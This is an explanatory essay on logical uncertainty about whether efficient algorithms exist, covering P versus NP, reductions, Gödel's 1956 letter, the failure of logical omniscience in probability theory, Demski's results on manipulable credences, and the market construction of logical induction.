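# Logical uncertainty about whether efficient algorithms exist

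## What is unknown when we do not know whether a fast algorithm exists?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts and axioms one already has, as opposed to uncertainty about the world. For example, someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may still not know the prime factors of a particular 400-digit number. The factors already follow from the number, so this person lacks a calculation rather than evidence about the world. The study of logical uncertainty concerns how such a reasoner should assign credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) and revise them as a calculation or proof progresses.

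Some of the most consequential cases of logical uncertainty concern algorithms, the step-by-step procedures computers carry out. Whether a fast algorithm exists for a given task is a mathematical fact, even before anyone thinks of the task, but people have to act without knowing it. Nearly all encryption on the internet relies on the unproven belief that certain calculations have no fast method. The best-known such question, whether P = NP, dates in its modern form from the early 1970s and was still open at the start of December 2026.

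### Running time

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's speed by how the number of elementary steps it takes grows with n, the length of the input. They use the worst case, so t(n) is the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of length n. They ignore constant factors when comparing growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines t(n) to be of order f(n) if there are a constant c and a threshold n₀ such that t(n) < c · f(n) for every n ≥ n₀.

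A running time is polynomial if it stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, a machine that performs a billion steps a second finishes n³ steps in a millisecond but needs about 4 × 10¹³ years for 2ⁿ steps, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. Faster hardware helps an exponential algorithm very little. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can run a cubic algorithm on inputs ten times as long, but it can only take an exponential algorithm from n = 100 to n = 110.

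Here n is the length of the input as written down, so a 400-digit number, which fits into a few lines of print, is a short input. Factoring it by trial division means trying divisors up to its square root, which can take 10²⁰⁰ divisions. Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor needs at most five divisions per decimal digit, so a computer finishes it almost instantly on numbers of the same size.

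In this field, an "efficient" algorithm is one whose running time is polynomial. By this definition, a running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰ is efficient and one of 1.0000001ⁿ is not, even though for n = 1,000,000 the first is 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps and the second is about one. In *P ?= NP*, a survey of the field, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2017) acknowledges this problem but replies that such running times seldom occur. Most of the problems in P that people care about have linear, quadratic or cubic algorithms, and where the first algorithm takes n⁶ or n¹⁰ steps, later work often lowers the exponent. Another reason to define efficiency as polynomial time is that adding, multiplying or composing polynomials gives another polynomial, so a program that chains together a few efficient programs is also efficient.

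### Checking an answer and finding one

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some program decides in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time.

The standard example is 3-SAT. Its input is a formula, which is a list of clauses over variables that can each be true or false. Each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", as in "a or not-b or c". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. A program can check an assignment in one pass through the list, but finding one that works by trying them all can take up to 2ⁿ checks for n variables.

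Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program that decides the question quickly does not need a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

Reductions make this a single question rather than thousands of separate ones. A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another, so that a fast algorithm for the second gives one for the first. For example, we can translate the problem of colouring a map with three colours, so that no two neighbours match, into 3-SAT. We give each region three variables, "red", "green" and "blue". We then write one clause per region, requiring at least one of its variables to be true, and three clauses per border, one to rule out each colour the two neighbours could share. The border clauses have only two literals, so we repeat one. A map with 50 regions and 120 borders becomes a formula with 150 variables and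 410 clauses, which has a satisfying assignment exactly when the map has a legal colouring. A fast program for 3-SAT therefore gives a fast program for map colouring.

Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that such a translation exists for every problem in NP, and Leonid Levin reached the same idea independently. The translation turns the checking program into a formula, with one variable for each bit of the program's memory at each step of its run. The clauses force each step to follow from the step before, while the bits of the certificate stay free. Some assignment then satisfies the formula exactly when some certificate makes the checker accept. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP can be translated into it in this way. Examples include 3-SAT, three-colouring a map, and the travelling salesman problem, which asks whether a round trip through a list of cities fits within a distance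 budget. An efficient algorithm for any of them would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP.

### Outputs, existence and speed

"Nobody knows whether this can be computed quickly" can cover different kinds of ignorance. The mildest is not knowing what a fixed computation would output. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*, a commentary from late 2026, describes what followed. By June 2003 researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. On 20 May 2004, after a computation that would have taken about 85 years on one of their machines, they proved that no tour could be shorter than Helsgaun's. For fourteen months nobody knew whether his tour was the shortest, but they did know a procedure that would settle the question, which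 was to list every tour, add up the distances in each and keep the shortest. That procedure is hopelessly slow, and the researchers found a faster way to get the same output.

Not knowing whether an algorithm exists is a different kind of ignorance. Mathematicians could always test any given number for primality by trial division, but for a long time they did not know whether a polynomial-time test existed. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena settled the question with a proof, published in 2004, that their algorithm is correct and runs in polynomial time on every number. Testing more numbers with the old methods could not have settled it. The same question about factoring is still open.

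We may also not know how large the best possible speed-up is. An upper bound is an amount of computation that is enough to do a task, and a lower bound is an amount that every algorithm needs. We can prove an upper bound by giving an algorithm. Lower bounds are much harder to prove, because the argument has to cover every algorithm, including those nobody has invented. For example, multiplying two n × n tables of numbers (matrices) by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and no method can use fewer than about n², because the answer has n² entries. The best exponent is therefore somewhere from 2 to 3. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reported that on 24 November 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a claimed proof that the exponent is exactly 2.25, with matching upper and lower bounds.

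Factoring shows how much faster the best known method can be than a naive one. For an n-digit number, trial division takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives about 2 to the power √n for the best method with a proven running time, and about 2 to the power n^(1/3) for the number field sieve, whose analysis depends on unproved conjectures. These figures predate a new factoring algorithm that Google published in late November 2026, which Aaronson described as important in theory but of no practical use against encryption, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026).

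We could learn whether P = NP and still know little about how fast 3-SAT can be solved. If P = NP, the best algorithm might still take n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. If P ≠ NP, it might take only 2 to the power √n, which is 1,024 steps at n = 100 and 2¹⁰⁰ at n = 10,000. In October 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both claimed to have 3-SAT algorithms that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT exists. The algorithms are subexponential but not polynomial, so, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* pointed out, they would not show that P = NP. In November, a group that included Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, was examining the work, with a warning that their participation was not a certification.

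### The logical form of P = NP

Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, one can write P = NP as a sentence about 3-SAT alone:

∃M ∃k ∀x: on input x, program M halts within |x|ᵏ + k steps and answers "yes" exactly when x has a satisfying assignment.

A fast algorithm exists if there are some program M and some number k such that, for all formulas x, M answers correctly within the polynomial bound that k sets for inputs of length |x|. Once someone picks a particular M, k and x, the question is only about the output of a fixed computation. We can answer it by running M for the allotted number of steps, trying all assignments to x by brute force, and comparing the results. The difficulty comes entirely from the quantifiers "there are" and "for all".

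No number of passed tests confirms that M works on all formulas, because it may fail on the next one. A single failure rules out that M with that k, but infinitely many other programs and larger values of k remain, any of which might succeed. One counterexample would refute Goldbach's conjecture, which says only that something holds "for all" even numbers above 2 (each is the sum of two primes), whereas P = NP says that "there is" a program and a k that work "for all" formulas, so no single observation can prove or refute it.

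For any finite list of formulas, there is a program that stores the right answers in a table and looks them up. This program quickly passes every test on the list, and it exists whether or not P = NP. Success on finitely many formulas therefore cannot prove that P = NP. Finitely many failures cannot prove that P ≠ NP either, because a good program may exist that nobody has tried. Test results may still be evidence that ought to change someone's credence, but only a proof settles the question, and it is conceivable that the usual axioms of mathematics allow no proof either way. Even someone who had a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would need a proof that it always answers correctly within its time bound.

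No such proof was public at the start of December 2026. According to the mathematics encyclopedia MathWorld, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed P versus NP as unsolved on 23 November. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic published claimed proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about algebraic counterparts of P and NP. Anthropic's proof had passed three independent proof-checking programs, but Root.cz found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. A correct proof of VP ≠ VNP would still leave P versus NP open.

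### A digit of π and a coin

Suppose someone has to bet on whether a coin about to be tossed will land heads, and on whether a particular digit of π, far beyond any yet computed, is a 7. A credence of one half seems right for heads, and one tenth for the 7. Both numbers can be used to set betting odds.

Everything the bettor knows about the coin, though, is compatible with both heads and tails, so predicting the result would take more information about the world. The definition of π, which the bettor already knows, is compatible with only one digit. The other nine contradict it, but nobody has derived the contradictions yet. A rival with a much larger computer and no further information about the world could win the bet on π every time, but the computer would not help with a fair coin.

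Alan Turing thought it a fallacy, though often a useful one, to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Aaronson used that remark as the epigraph to his 2011 essay. Ordinary probability theory makes the same assumption, called logical omniscience, so it requires the bettor to give the true digit of π a probability of 1.

Uncertainty about whether P = NP is like uncertainty about the digit, not the coin, but it is harder to deal with in two respects. First, nobody can start a calculation confident that it will end with the answer. Second, it is harder to choose a starting probability. One tenth is a natural choice for the digit because the ten candidates look alike and appear about equally often in the known part of the sequence. The two possible answers to P = NP do not look alike at all, and it is far from clear what to compare them with.

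### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Fifteen years before Cook's paper, the logician Kurt Gödel raised a version of the question in a letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. Gödel (1956) considers a machine that takes a logical formula F and a number n and decides whether F has a proof n symbols long. Such a machine is easy to build, since it can try every string of n symbols. Gödel writes φ(n) for the most steps the machine needs for any formula, and asks how fast φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine.

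Gödel thought the consequences would be of the greatest importance if φ(n) grew only like k · n, or even k · n². Church and Turing had shown in the 1930s that no machine can decide, for every formula, whether it has a proof of any length. That limit would hardly matter with a fast machine for proofs of bounded length, because a mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found nothing, there would be no sense in thinking about the problem further. Apart from setting up the axioms, a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. Aaronson notes that if any fixed power of n is allowed in place of n or n², Gödel's question becomes exactly P versus NP. The letter came to light only around 1989, and Urquhart writes in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* that one can see in it the first formulation of the problem.

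Unlike most computer scientists today, Gödel thought it quite possible that φ(n) grows that slowly, and he gave two reasons. First, the only lower bound he could see how to get was φ(n) ≥ k · n, which does not rule out a fast machine. (He stated this bound without proof; the editors of the letter note that Samuel Buss presented a proof in 1992.) Second, mathematicians had already found shortcuts of the required size for other problems, cutting a search through N candidates to about log N steps. His example was the quadratic residue symbol, a quantity in number theory that can be computed by applying the law of reciprocity repeatedly.

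Neither reason is strong on its own. Nobody can prove a lower bound, but that may be because lower bounds are hard to prove, and a shortcut for one problem may not work for another. Gödel seems to have wanted more cases, because he went on to ask about testing whether a number is prime, and about how far one can in general reduce the number of steps in finite combinatorial problems compared with exhaustive search. Primality testing turned out to have a shortcut 48 years later.

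### Who has to act before the answer comes

Someone choosing a cipher faces this question most directly. Breaking a typical cipher means finding a key, and a program can quickly check whether a key is right, so a practical algorithm showing that P = NP would break nearly all the cryptography used on the internet. A proof that P ≠ NP would not guarantee that a cipher is secure, because it would show only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, while a cipher has to resist attack on keys drawn at random. In a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency, quoted by Aaronson, John Nash conjectured that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers, the work of finding the key grows exponentially with the key's length. He added that he could not prove this and did not expect anyone to.

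The chooser may also know less than others do. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that on 2 December 2026 US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day NIST (2026), the US institute that sets cryptographic standards, said it was still confident in its newer standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and told organisations to move to them faster. NIST was acting on a credence that those standards are safe, since no theorem guarantees it.

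Bounds also help people decide whether to keep looking for something better. A planner who had Helsgaun's tour in June 2003 knew that further search could save at most 69 units, less than a hundredth of one per cent, and could reasonably have stopped there. A researcher with an n³ algorithm and a lower bound of n² cannot tell whether a large improvement is possible. The gap might be closed by finding a faster algorithm or by proving that none exists, and years of work would go towards a different goal in each case.

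Finally, some people try to predict what a more capable reasoner, either a machine or a future generation of mathematicians, could compute. A proven lower bound holds for any such reasoner that works within the proof's model of computation. The fact that today's experts know no fast algorithm is much weaker evidence of a limit, since a better reasoner may find one. Aaronson cautions against relying on P ≠ NP here. It would limit all classical digital computers, and plausibly human brains as well, but a machine could outdo people without solving every NP problem in polynomial time. It would only need heuristics that, though imperfect, were better than people's. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post of 10 June on the blog Computational Complexity, goes further and says that AI and other advances already bring most of the good consequences of P = NP while cryptographic codes stay unbroken.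 Forecasters therefore have to ask about particular tasks at particular sizes, and for most of these nobody has a useful lower bound.

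## Why does ordinary probability theory give no answer?

Anyone who relies on a cipher whose security is unproven is acting on a credence about mathematics, and probability theory is the obvious place to look for rules about credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the axioms in a form that applies to sentences. P(A) is never negative, P(A) = 1 if A is a logical truth, and P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B are logically incompatible. These rules work well for coins and weather, but in mathematics they forbid nearly every credence that a person without a proof would want to hold.

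### Certainty about every theorem

Take someone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and let t be any theorem. A proof of t uses only finitely many axioms. Call their conjunction a, so that P(a) = 1. Because t follows from a, the sentence "not-a or t" is a logical truth and has probability 1. It holds in two incompatible cases, either when a is false or when a and t are both true, so the addition rule gives

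P(not-a) + P(a and t) = 1.

Let a be the conjunction of the axioms used to prove a theorem t. Since P(a) = 1 and a implies t, P(t) = 1. If the axioms refute a sentence s, then not-s is a theorem, so P(s) = 0.

This argument holds however long the proof is and whether or not anyone has found it. In June 2003 a coherent reasoner would already have been certain that Helsgaun's tour of Sweden was the shortest, eleven months before the computation finished. Such a reasoner is also certain whether any given 3-SAT formula has a satisfying assignment, because a list of every assignment and its result proves the answer. A coherent reasoner can give P = NP a credence of 3 per cent only if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Someone who gives it 3 per cent and expects a proof of P ≠ NP one day is therefore incoherent if that expectation is right.

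Ordinary reasoning goes wrong if one ignores the rule and keeps the intermediate credence. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* describes a bettor who gives probability one half to the googolth digit of π (digit number 10¹⁰⁰) being even and one half to its being odd. One of these statements is false, and in classical logic everything follows from a false mathematical statement, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. By that reasoning, the bet is worth at least half a billion dollars. A usable theory must specify which consequences a reasoner may draw from a possibility that is a contradiction.

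### Credences that no program can compute

A much bigger computer would not help, because no program can compute coherent credences for all the sentences of arithmetic. Suppose a program could compute them to within 0.1. We could then label each sentence "yes" if its output is at least 0.5 and "no" otherwise. Every theorem would get a "yes" and every refutable sentence a "no". Sentences that the axioms leave open could get either label.

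Suppose a second program, q, uses the first to look up the label of the sentence "q halts and prints 0", which we call σ. (A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text, so q can generate this sentence.) If the label is "yes", q prints 1, and if it is "no", q prints 0.

In the "yes" case σ is false, and writing out q's run step by step refutes it in arithmetic, so the label should have been "no". In the "no" case σ is true, and the written-out run proves it, so the label should have been "yes". The labelling program fails on σ in both cases, so if arithmetic is consistent, no program can separate the theorems of arithmetic from its refutable sentences. Logicians call these two sets recursively inseparable. Abram Demski draws the same conclusion about coherent credences in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*.

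### Coherent credences as an ideal

Coherent distributions over sentences still exist mathematically, and the logician Haim Gaifman showed what they look like in 1964. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) starts from his result. A complete theory declares every sentence of arithmetic true or false without contradicting the axioms or itself. A coherent distribution spreads a total weight of 1 over all such theories, and P(A) is the weight of those in which A is true. The theories all agree about theorems, so the distribution can be uncertain only about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the state of knowledge of someone who has thought forever.

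Demski proposed a specific distribution of this kind in 2012, defined by building a complete theory at random. One repeatedly draws a program, with shorter programs more likely, and reads its output as a list of claims. One adds the claims to the theory if they are consistent with the axioms and everything accepted so far, and otherwise discards the program. The probability of A is the chance that A ends up in the theory. Hutter and colleagues did related work in 2013 for higher-order logic, in which statements can also be about all properties or all functions.

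Nobody can carry out Demski's procedure exactly, because no program can always tell whether a list of claims is consistent. But a program can print a series of estimates that converges to the right probability for each sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this guarantees little, because the estimates may be arbitrary until the program finds a proof or finishes the computation in question, and only then jump to 1 or 0. A planner with such a program in June 2003 might have seen a probability of 0.02 on Monday and 0.9 on Tuesday that Helsgaun's tour was optimal, and learned nothing from either number.

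Some natural versions of the ideal are even further out of reach. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from two demands that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made of any system of inductive credences. The system's language should be rich enough for science, and a learning machine should be able to use the system. They take the second demand to mean that, ideally, a program can compute the credences or, at the very least, a formula of arithmetic can define them. The minimum requirement is much weaker because arithmetic can define many things that no program can compute.

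The best-known system for assigning probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, which Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, gives probability 1 to every arithmetical truth, including truths that have no proof. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths. A formula that defined the system's probabilities would also define that set, as the arithmetical sentences with probability 1, so no formula of arithmetic can define those probabilities.

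Mercier and colleagues trace the problem to the Gaifman condition, which sets the probability that some number has a property equal to the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one number up to n has it. The condition connects general claims to their instances, which is desirable when instances are the evidence. But it also forces a coherent distribution over the sentences of arithmetic to assign probability 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one.

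P = NP illustrates this. It says that some program M and some number k work for all formulas x. For a fixed M, k and x, a finite calculation settles the claim, so its coherent probability is already 0 or 1. The probability that M and k work for all x is a limit of zeros and ones, so it is also 0 or 1, and the same reasoning applies to the probability that such an M and k exist. A reasoner who obeys the condition is therefore certain of the right answer to P versus NP, even if no proof exists either way.

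Dropping the condition helps somewhat. Mercier and colleagues show that if credences have to respect only what is provable, none is computable, but some can be defined in arithmetic and approached in the limit by a program. They consider these approximations useless in practice, because no one can tell at any finite stage how far the current estimate is from its limit, or even whether it is too high or too low. Statisticians also rely on limits, but they have theorems about how fast an estimate improves as data accumulate, whereas someone who has to choose a cipher this year has no such guarantee for these credences.

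### What the philosophers gave up

Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, acknowledged the problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He observed that a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the stake. He kept the theory but did not resolve the difficulty.

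The statistician I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone. A chess player who analyses a position may become more confident that White wins, although the player has observed nothing new and the rules and the position already determine the result of perfect play. Good called such credences evolving, and later dynamic, probabilities. This describes what mathematicians do, but it no longer requires their credences to be coherent at any particular moment. Daniel Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) describes coherence on this view as a goal, with the theorems of probability applying only at the end of inquiry.

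Garber also complains that the approach gives too little guidance. Suppose a scientist gives 0.2 to "h and e are both true", 0.3 to "h is true and e is false", and 0.5 to "h is false", where h is a hypothesis and e is a result. She then discovers that h implies e, so she has to move the 0.3 elsewhere. Her credence in h stays at 0.5 if she moves it all to "h and e are both true", but falls to 0.2 if she moves it all to "h is false". Both changes restore coherence, and nothing in the approach favours either.

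In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking weakened the probability axioms by replacing what is logically possible with what is possible as far as the person knows. Credences in two claims then have to add up only when the person knows that the claims exclude each other. On Hacking's account, someone can know p and know that p implies q but still doubt q, because they have never put the two together. The theory can therefore no longer be used to criticise people for missing an easy consequence, since its requirements depend on what they have already worked out.

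Garber, who wanted to keep more of the standard theory, argued from an example in physics. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known of the anomaly for more than half a century, so its probability was already 1, and by the usual rule it could not raise the probability of anything. Garber replied that Einstein became more confident because he discovered a logical relation between the theory and the anomaly. A logically omniscient reasoner would have seen that relation on first writing down the theory, so it could not have discovered it later. An account of learning from evidence therefore has to explain how people learn logical facts too. Garber also thought it absurd to call someone irrational for not knowing the smallest prime above a million when nobody calls it irrational not to know how many volumes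 the Library of Congress holds.

Garber's solution lets the sentence "h implies e" have a probability between 0 and 1, and the reasoner updates on it in the ordinary way when a proof arrives. To make this coherent, Garber requires omniscience only about truth-functional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner treats "h implies e" as an unanalysed unit, with an added rule that anyone certain of both h and the implication is also certain of e. Colin Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) that this approach has serious internal difficulties and that classical Bayesian theory can handle old evidence without it.

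Even the truth-functional omniscience that Garber keeps demands a lot of computation. Suppose his reasoner gives some positive probability to every way of making the basic sentences true or false. Her credence in a 3-SAT formula is then above zero exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. If she could compute her credences in polynomial time, she would have an efficient algorithm for 3-SAT, and P would equal NP. Truth-functional coherence is computable, unlike coherence over arithmetic, but in general it may be just as impractical.

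Gaifman returned to the problem in 2004 with a proposal for reasoners with limited resources. Such a reasoner considers a finite collection of sentences at a time, and its credences are coherent over those sentences, given the implications it can establish with its limited capacity for deduction. This makes coherence attainable, but the reasoner no longer has a single set of credences for the whole language. A credence can change because the reasoner has started to consider another sentence, and the proposal alone does not determine which sentences to consider.

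### Who can collect the sure loss?

The usual defence of the axioms is that people who violate them can be made to lose money. Suppose someone gives credence 0.6 to a sentence and 0.6 to its negation. A bookmaker can sell them two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the sentence is true and one that pays $1 if it is false. The bookmaker collects $1.20, pays out $1, and keeps 20 cents whichever ticket wins, without needing to know anything about the subject.

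Suppose someone has credence 0.1 that a remote digit of π is 7, and 0.9 that it is not, when the digit is in fact 3. They would pay ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is 7. The ticket loses in every possible state of the world, so by the standard definition their credences are incoherent. But a bookmaker can be sure of keeping the ten cents only after ruling out a 7. If that takes a thousand dollars' worth of computing, nobody can make a sure profit from the bet, and a bettor who spent that much to avoid losing ten cents would be much worse off, so it is hard to call the credence of 0.1 irrational.

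However, it can be much harder for some people than for others to find a bet that someone else will lose. Someone who multiplies two 200-digit primes knows the factors of the product without any search, and could win every bet about them against a person who has seen only the product. The loser is in much the same position as someone who bets on a coin with a person who has already looked at it. This is a reason to be careful about whose bets to accept, but it gives no reason to hold a different credence.

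MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, gives an account of fair bets for reasoners with limited computing power. A credence in a mathematical statement is a number that encodes the bets a person would accept on it. MacFie asks which credences are good, given how much computation they take. For a single yes-or-no question, the best credence is trivial to compute, because one of two tiny programs, "print 1" and "print 0", gives the truth with almost no computation, even if nobody knows which one. MacFie therefore judges a method for producing credences by its results over a whole set of questions.

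A scoring rule makes the judgement precise. One such rule squares the difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. Suppose the questions are whether each of many remote digits of π is a 7, and one in ten is. Answering 0.1 every time gives an average score of 0.09, answering 0 gives 0.10, and answering 0.5 gives 0.25. Computing every digit gives a perfect score of 0 but may take more computation than is allowed. MacFie fixes a limit on resources, such as polynomial time, and looks for the method that scores best within it.

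The score has to be an average over some distribution of questions. If only the worst case counted, always answering one half would do at least as well as any method that could not solve the problem exactly. Research on optimal estimators, which compares estimates with the predictions of fast programs, develops this idea further.

This answers the betting argument for digits of π and for 3-SAT formulas drawn from a known source. A credence can be fair even if someone with unlimited computing power would profit from it. This approach helps much less with P = NP. MacFie excludes statements that might be undecidable, because bets on them might never pay out, and accepts that people may reasonably disagree about which set a question belongs in. P = NP may be undecidable, and it is unclear which other questions are similar enough to be scored with it.

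Limiting everyone's computing power does not fully protect a reasoner from exploitation either. MacFie describes a market in which a seller uses a polynomial-time program to price whether formulas are satisfiable, and buyers also have polynomial time, possibly a larger polynomial than the seller's. From a 2007 theorem by Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma, MacFie concludes that unless P = NP, some buyer can make more than a fixed profit at infinitely many input lengths. So if P ≠ NP, a reasoner who must set prices quickly cannot avoid every loss that an efficient opponent could find. Logical inductors, which use a simulated market to relax coherence, meet a weaker standard that only prevents efficient traders from winning without limit.

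### Steering a mathematician with true theorems

Suppose a reasoner settles for computable credences that respect truth-functional logic, and updates them by ordinary conditional probability whenever someone announces a theorem. Demski proves that if the reasoner gives no theorem probability zero, another person can push the reasoner's credence in an unsettled sentence as low or as high as they like by announcing only theorems. He credits the proof mainly to Scott Garrabrant.

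Let x be the unsettled sentence, say P = NP, with a starting credence of 0.5. The manipulator looks for a theorem t to which the reasoner gives a probability of at most 0.5 given x. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise every theorem would have a probability above 0.5 given x, and every refutable sentence would have one below 0.5, so a program could separate the two sets by checking this probability. That is impossible, as shown using the program q.

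Say the reasoner gives t a probability of 0.4 if x is true. The reasoner's credence is then divided as follows:

| Case | Before | After learning "x implies t" |
|---|---|---|
| x and t | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| x and not-t | 0.3 | 0 |
| not-x | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The manipulator now announces that x implies t. This is a theorem because t is one, but the manipulator does not mention that. The announcement rules out the case where x is true and t is false, so the reasoner rescales the other two cases to add up to 1. Its credence in x falls from 0.5 to 0.29.

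In general, each such announcement cuts the odds on x at least in half. The updated credences still satisfy all the assumptions, so the manipulator can find another theorem and repeat the process. After ten rounds, even odds fall to 1:1,024 or lower. To raise the credence, the manipulator does the same to not-x, announcing theorems of the form "not-x implies t". By alternating, the manipulator can keep moving the credence down and up for as long as x remains unsettled. If x is provable, the reasoner may be almost certain that it is false just before the proof appears.

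The reasoner makes no mistake in any single update, and the manipulator never lies. Demski's follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, suggests that the manipulation is also fairly easy, since a manipulator too weak to find theorems that halve the odds can use theorems that shift them less.

Demski worries more about reasoners who mislead themselves through their choice of what to prove next than about hostile outsiders. A research community that kept deriving surprising consequences of P = NP, and never examined the consequences of P ≠ NP, could become nearly certain of P ≠ NP whether or not it was true. The reasoner in the proof ignores how someone came to select each theorem. By contrast, a person guessing the mix of colours in a pit of balls would want to know whether the balls they were shown had been picked at random.

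In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Demski explains Sam Eisenstat's way of making credences account for how theorems are selected for announcement. Eisenstat models the order of announcements as a sequence of random draws. Each sentence has a fixed positive probability of being drawn, and a draw is rejected if it contradicts earlier ones in truth-functional logic. When the fifth theorem arrives, the reasoner updates both on its truth and on its having come fifth. A program can compute these credences to any accuracy. While x is unsettled, it might be drawn next, so its credence never falls below the fixed probability of drawing x. Since not-x might also be drawn next, the credence in x never rises above one minus the fixed probability of drawing not-x. The credences also converge, and if every theorem is eventually announced, their limit is a coherent distribution that does not depend on the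 order of announcement.

The floor and ceiling may still let the credence move a great deal before then. If the probability of drawing a sentence halves with each bit of its length, a 40-bit sentence has a floor of about one in a trillion. P = NP is far longer than 40 bits when written in the language of arithmetic, so its floor is far lower. Eisenstat's construction rules out unlimited swings, but it does not guarantee a reasonable credence in P = NP at any time before a proof arrives.

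## How does logical induction assign probabilities to unproved statements?

A mathematician's credence in a conjecture can improve long before anyone proves it, because there are patterns in the theorems already proved. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give a computable procedure that improves its credences in this way for every sentence of a formal language such as arithmetic. They treat credences as market prices and require that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited loss.

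This requirement is weaker in two ways than the one in the sure-loss argument for the probability axioms. It covers only traders that run in polynomial time, so the reasoner may still be open to a winning bet that a bookmaker would need a thousand years of computing to find. It also allows any finite loss, however large.

### Sentences as shares

The reasoner receives theorems from a slow but reliable source, which Garrabrant and colleagues call a deductive process. On day n it produces a finite list Dₙ of sentences, which includes everything on the previous day's list. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Every theorem appears eventually, but one whose shortest proof takes a million characters appears only on day one million.

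On each day n, the reasoner publishes a price pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a price of 30 cents expresses a credence of 0.3. The reasoner must buy and sell shares at the published prices.

A trader is a program that looks for mistakes in these prices and writes out a strategy each day. The strategy contains a formula for the number of shares to buy of each of finitely many sentences, with negative numbers for sales. Each formula can use all prices up to and including that day's. The program must write the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The number of shares must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

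A trader can make money without estimating whether φ is true. For example, a simple trader can compare the prices of φ and "not-not-φ", then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one in proportion to the gap. If φ costs 40 cents and "not-not-φ" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not-not-φ" for 5. The two holdings cancel out because both sentences have the same truth value, whatever φ means, and the trader keeps one cent.

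### What counts as exploitation

Some sentences are never proved or disproved, so traders cannot always wait for their shares to pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value each trader's holdings in every world that is still open. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is open on day n if its labels follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and every sentence in Dₙ, the list of theorems so far, is labeled true. A world that contradicts the axioms of arithmetic may stay open for a long time, because the list does not yet contain the theorems that would expose the contradiction.

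Let Tᵢ be the trade on day i, including the cash paid or received, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be the total value of the first n trades in the world W. A trader exploits the prices if the set

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W open on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence enters the list on day 10. On day 9, some open world still makes the sentence false, and in that world the trader is down $4.50. From day 10 on, each share is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader is up $5 on day 10 and gains another 50 cents every day after that. The trader exploits the prices because its losses never exceed $4.50 and its gains have no limit.

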